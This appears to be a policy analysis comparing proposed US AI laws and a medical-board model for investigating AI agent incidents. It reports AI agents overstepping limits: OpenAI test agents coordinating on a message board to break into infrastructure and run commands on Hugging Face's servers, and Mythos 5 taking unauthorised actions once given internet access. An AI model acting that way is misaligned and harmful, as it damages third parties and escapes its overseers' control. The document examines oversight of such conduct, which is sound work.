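By early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating advanced AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ in how much they would do about a model's behaviour, as distinct from its release.

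| Proposal | Release of the model | Later behaviour | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release | Less central | Release |
| FRONTIER Act | Government could block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards | July version required incident reports and continuing risk assessments | Both, lightly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluations, with power to block a model | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Both |

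Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most closely resembles FDA approval. It would have been of limited use in July, because a licence to release a model does not directly control what happens to a model that is still inside the company.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which also required independent audits. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Incident reports would have given a regulator something to investigate, but a developer can report only the incidents it notices, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one of its own.

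The SAFE AI Act fits these cases best. Under it, an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for its losses. But the act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

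### Faulty tests or bad conduct

Security engineers attribute the break-ins to the companies' failure to contain their agents. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about an attacker, and that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic cited a "failure of operational security", as TechSpot reported, and believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

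OpenAI's figures support this view. After the incident, the company found that the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tests were also faulty. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

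This is convincing as an account of how to prevent the same break-ins. It works less well for agents in general, because an agent that does useful work can't stay isolated. A prescribing agent, for example, has to connect to pharmacies and patient records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test, where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

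The agents' behaviour also varied in ways that the test setup cannot explain. Some OpenAI agents refused to join an attack that hundreds of others joined from the same message board. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed, but similar changes had little effect on Mythos 5. A supervisor would want to know about this difference before trusting either model with real work, and inspecting the network would not reveal it.

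The companies can both isolate agents better and investigate their conduct, and they are now doing some of each. The disagreement is over whether the investigations need a permanent body with legal powers. According to The Decoder, METR proposed in late July that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. That could work well with a cooperative company, but it gives the public little protection if a company doesn't want to find out what its agents did.

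### What a medical board could have demanded

| | A medical board investigating a doctor | OpenAI's incident | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Hospitals and insurers must report certain events to a federal data bank | No general duty to report an agent's conduct | The same |
| Scope | The board decides, within its legal powers | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | Agreed with METR, and much wider |
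| Records | The board can compel them | METR saw what OpenAI shared; the state issued subpoenas | METR sees what its agreement covers |
| Suspension | The board, at once if the danger is immediate | OpenAI, or a court after a lawsuit | Anthropic, or a court after a lawsuit |

Like a medical board, California's attorney general could issue subpoenas. His office sent them to OpenAI and alleges that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A doctor can also delay a board's request for records, but the board can threaten the doctor's licence, while the attorney general had to file a lawsuit. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, also jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

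The power to suspend would have been most useful in early July, between the outage and the attack. OpenAI's security staff had rebuilt the system and wanted to restart the tests. An outside official who knew about both the outage and the May sightings could have blocked the restart until somebody explained what the agents had been doing. But someone would have had to tell the official about both, and OpenAI's own managers had not connected them.

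A standing body would also need some powers that medical boards lack, including the power to order a company to preserve a suspended model and let investigators run it under guard, so that they could repeat what Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It would need computing power and analysis software that did not come from the company under investigation. It would also have to work in days. The agents at OpenAI took less than three days to go from their first message on the rebuilt system to running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a medical board could barely begin reviewing a complaint in that time.
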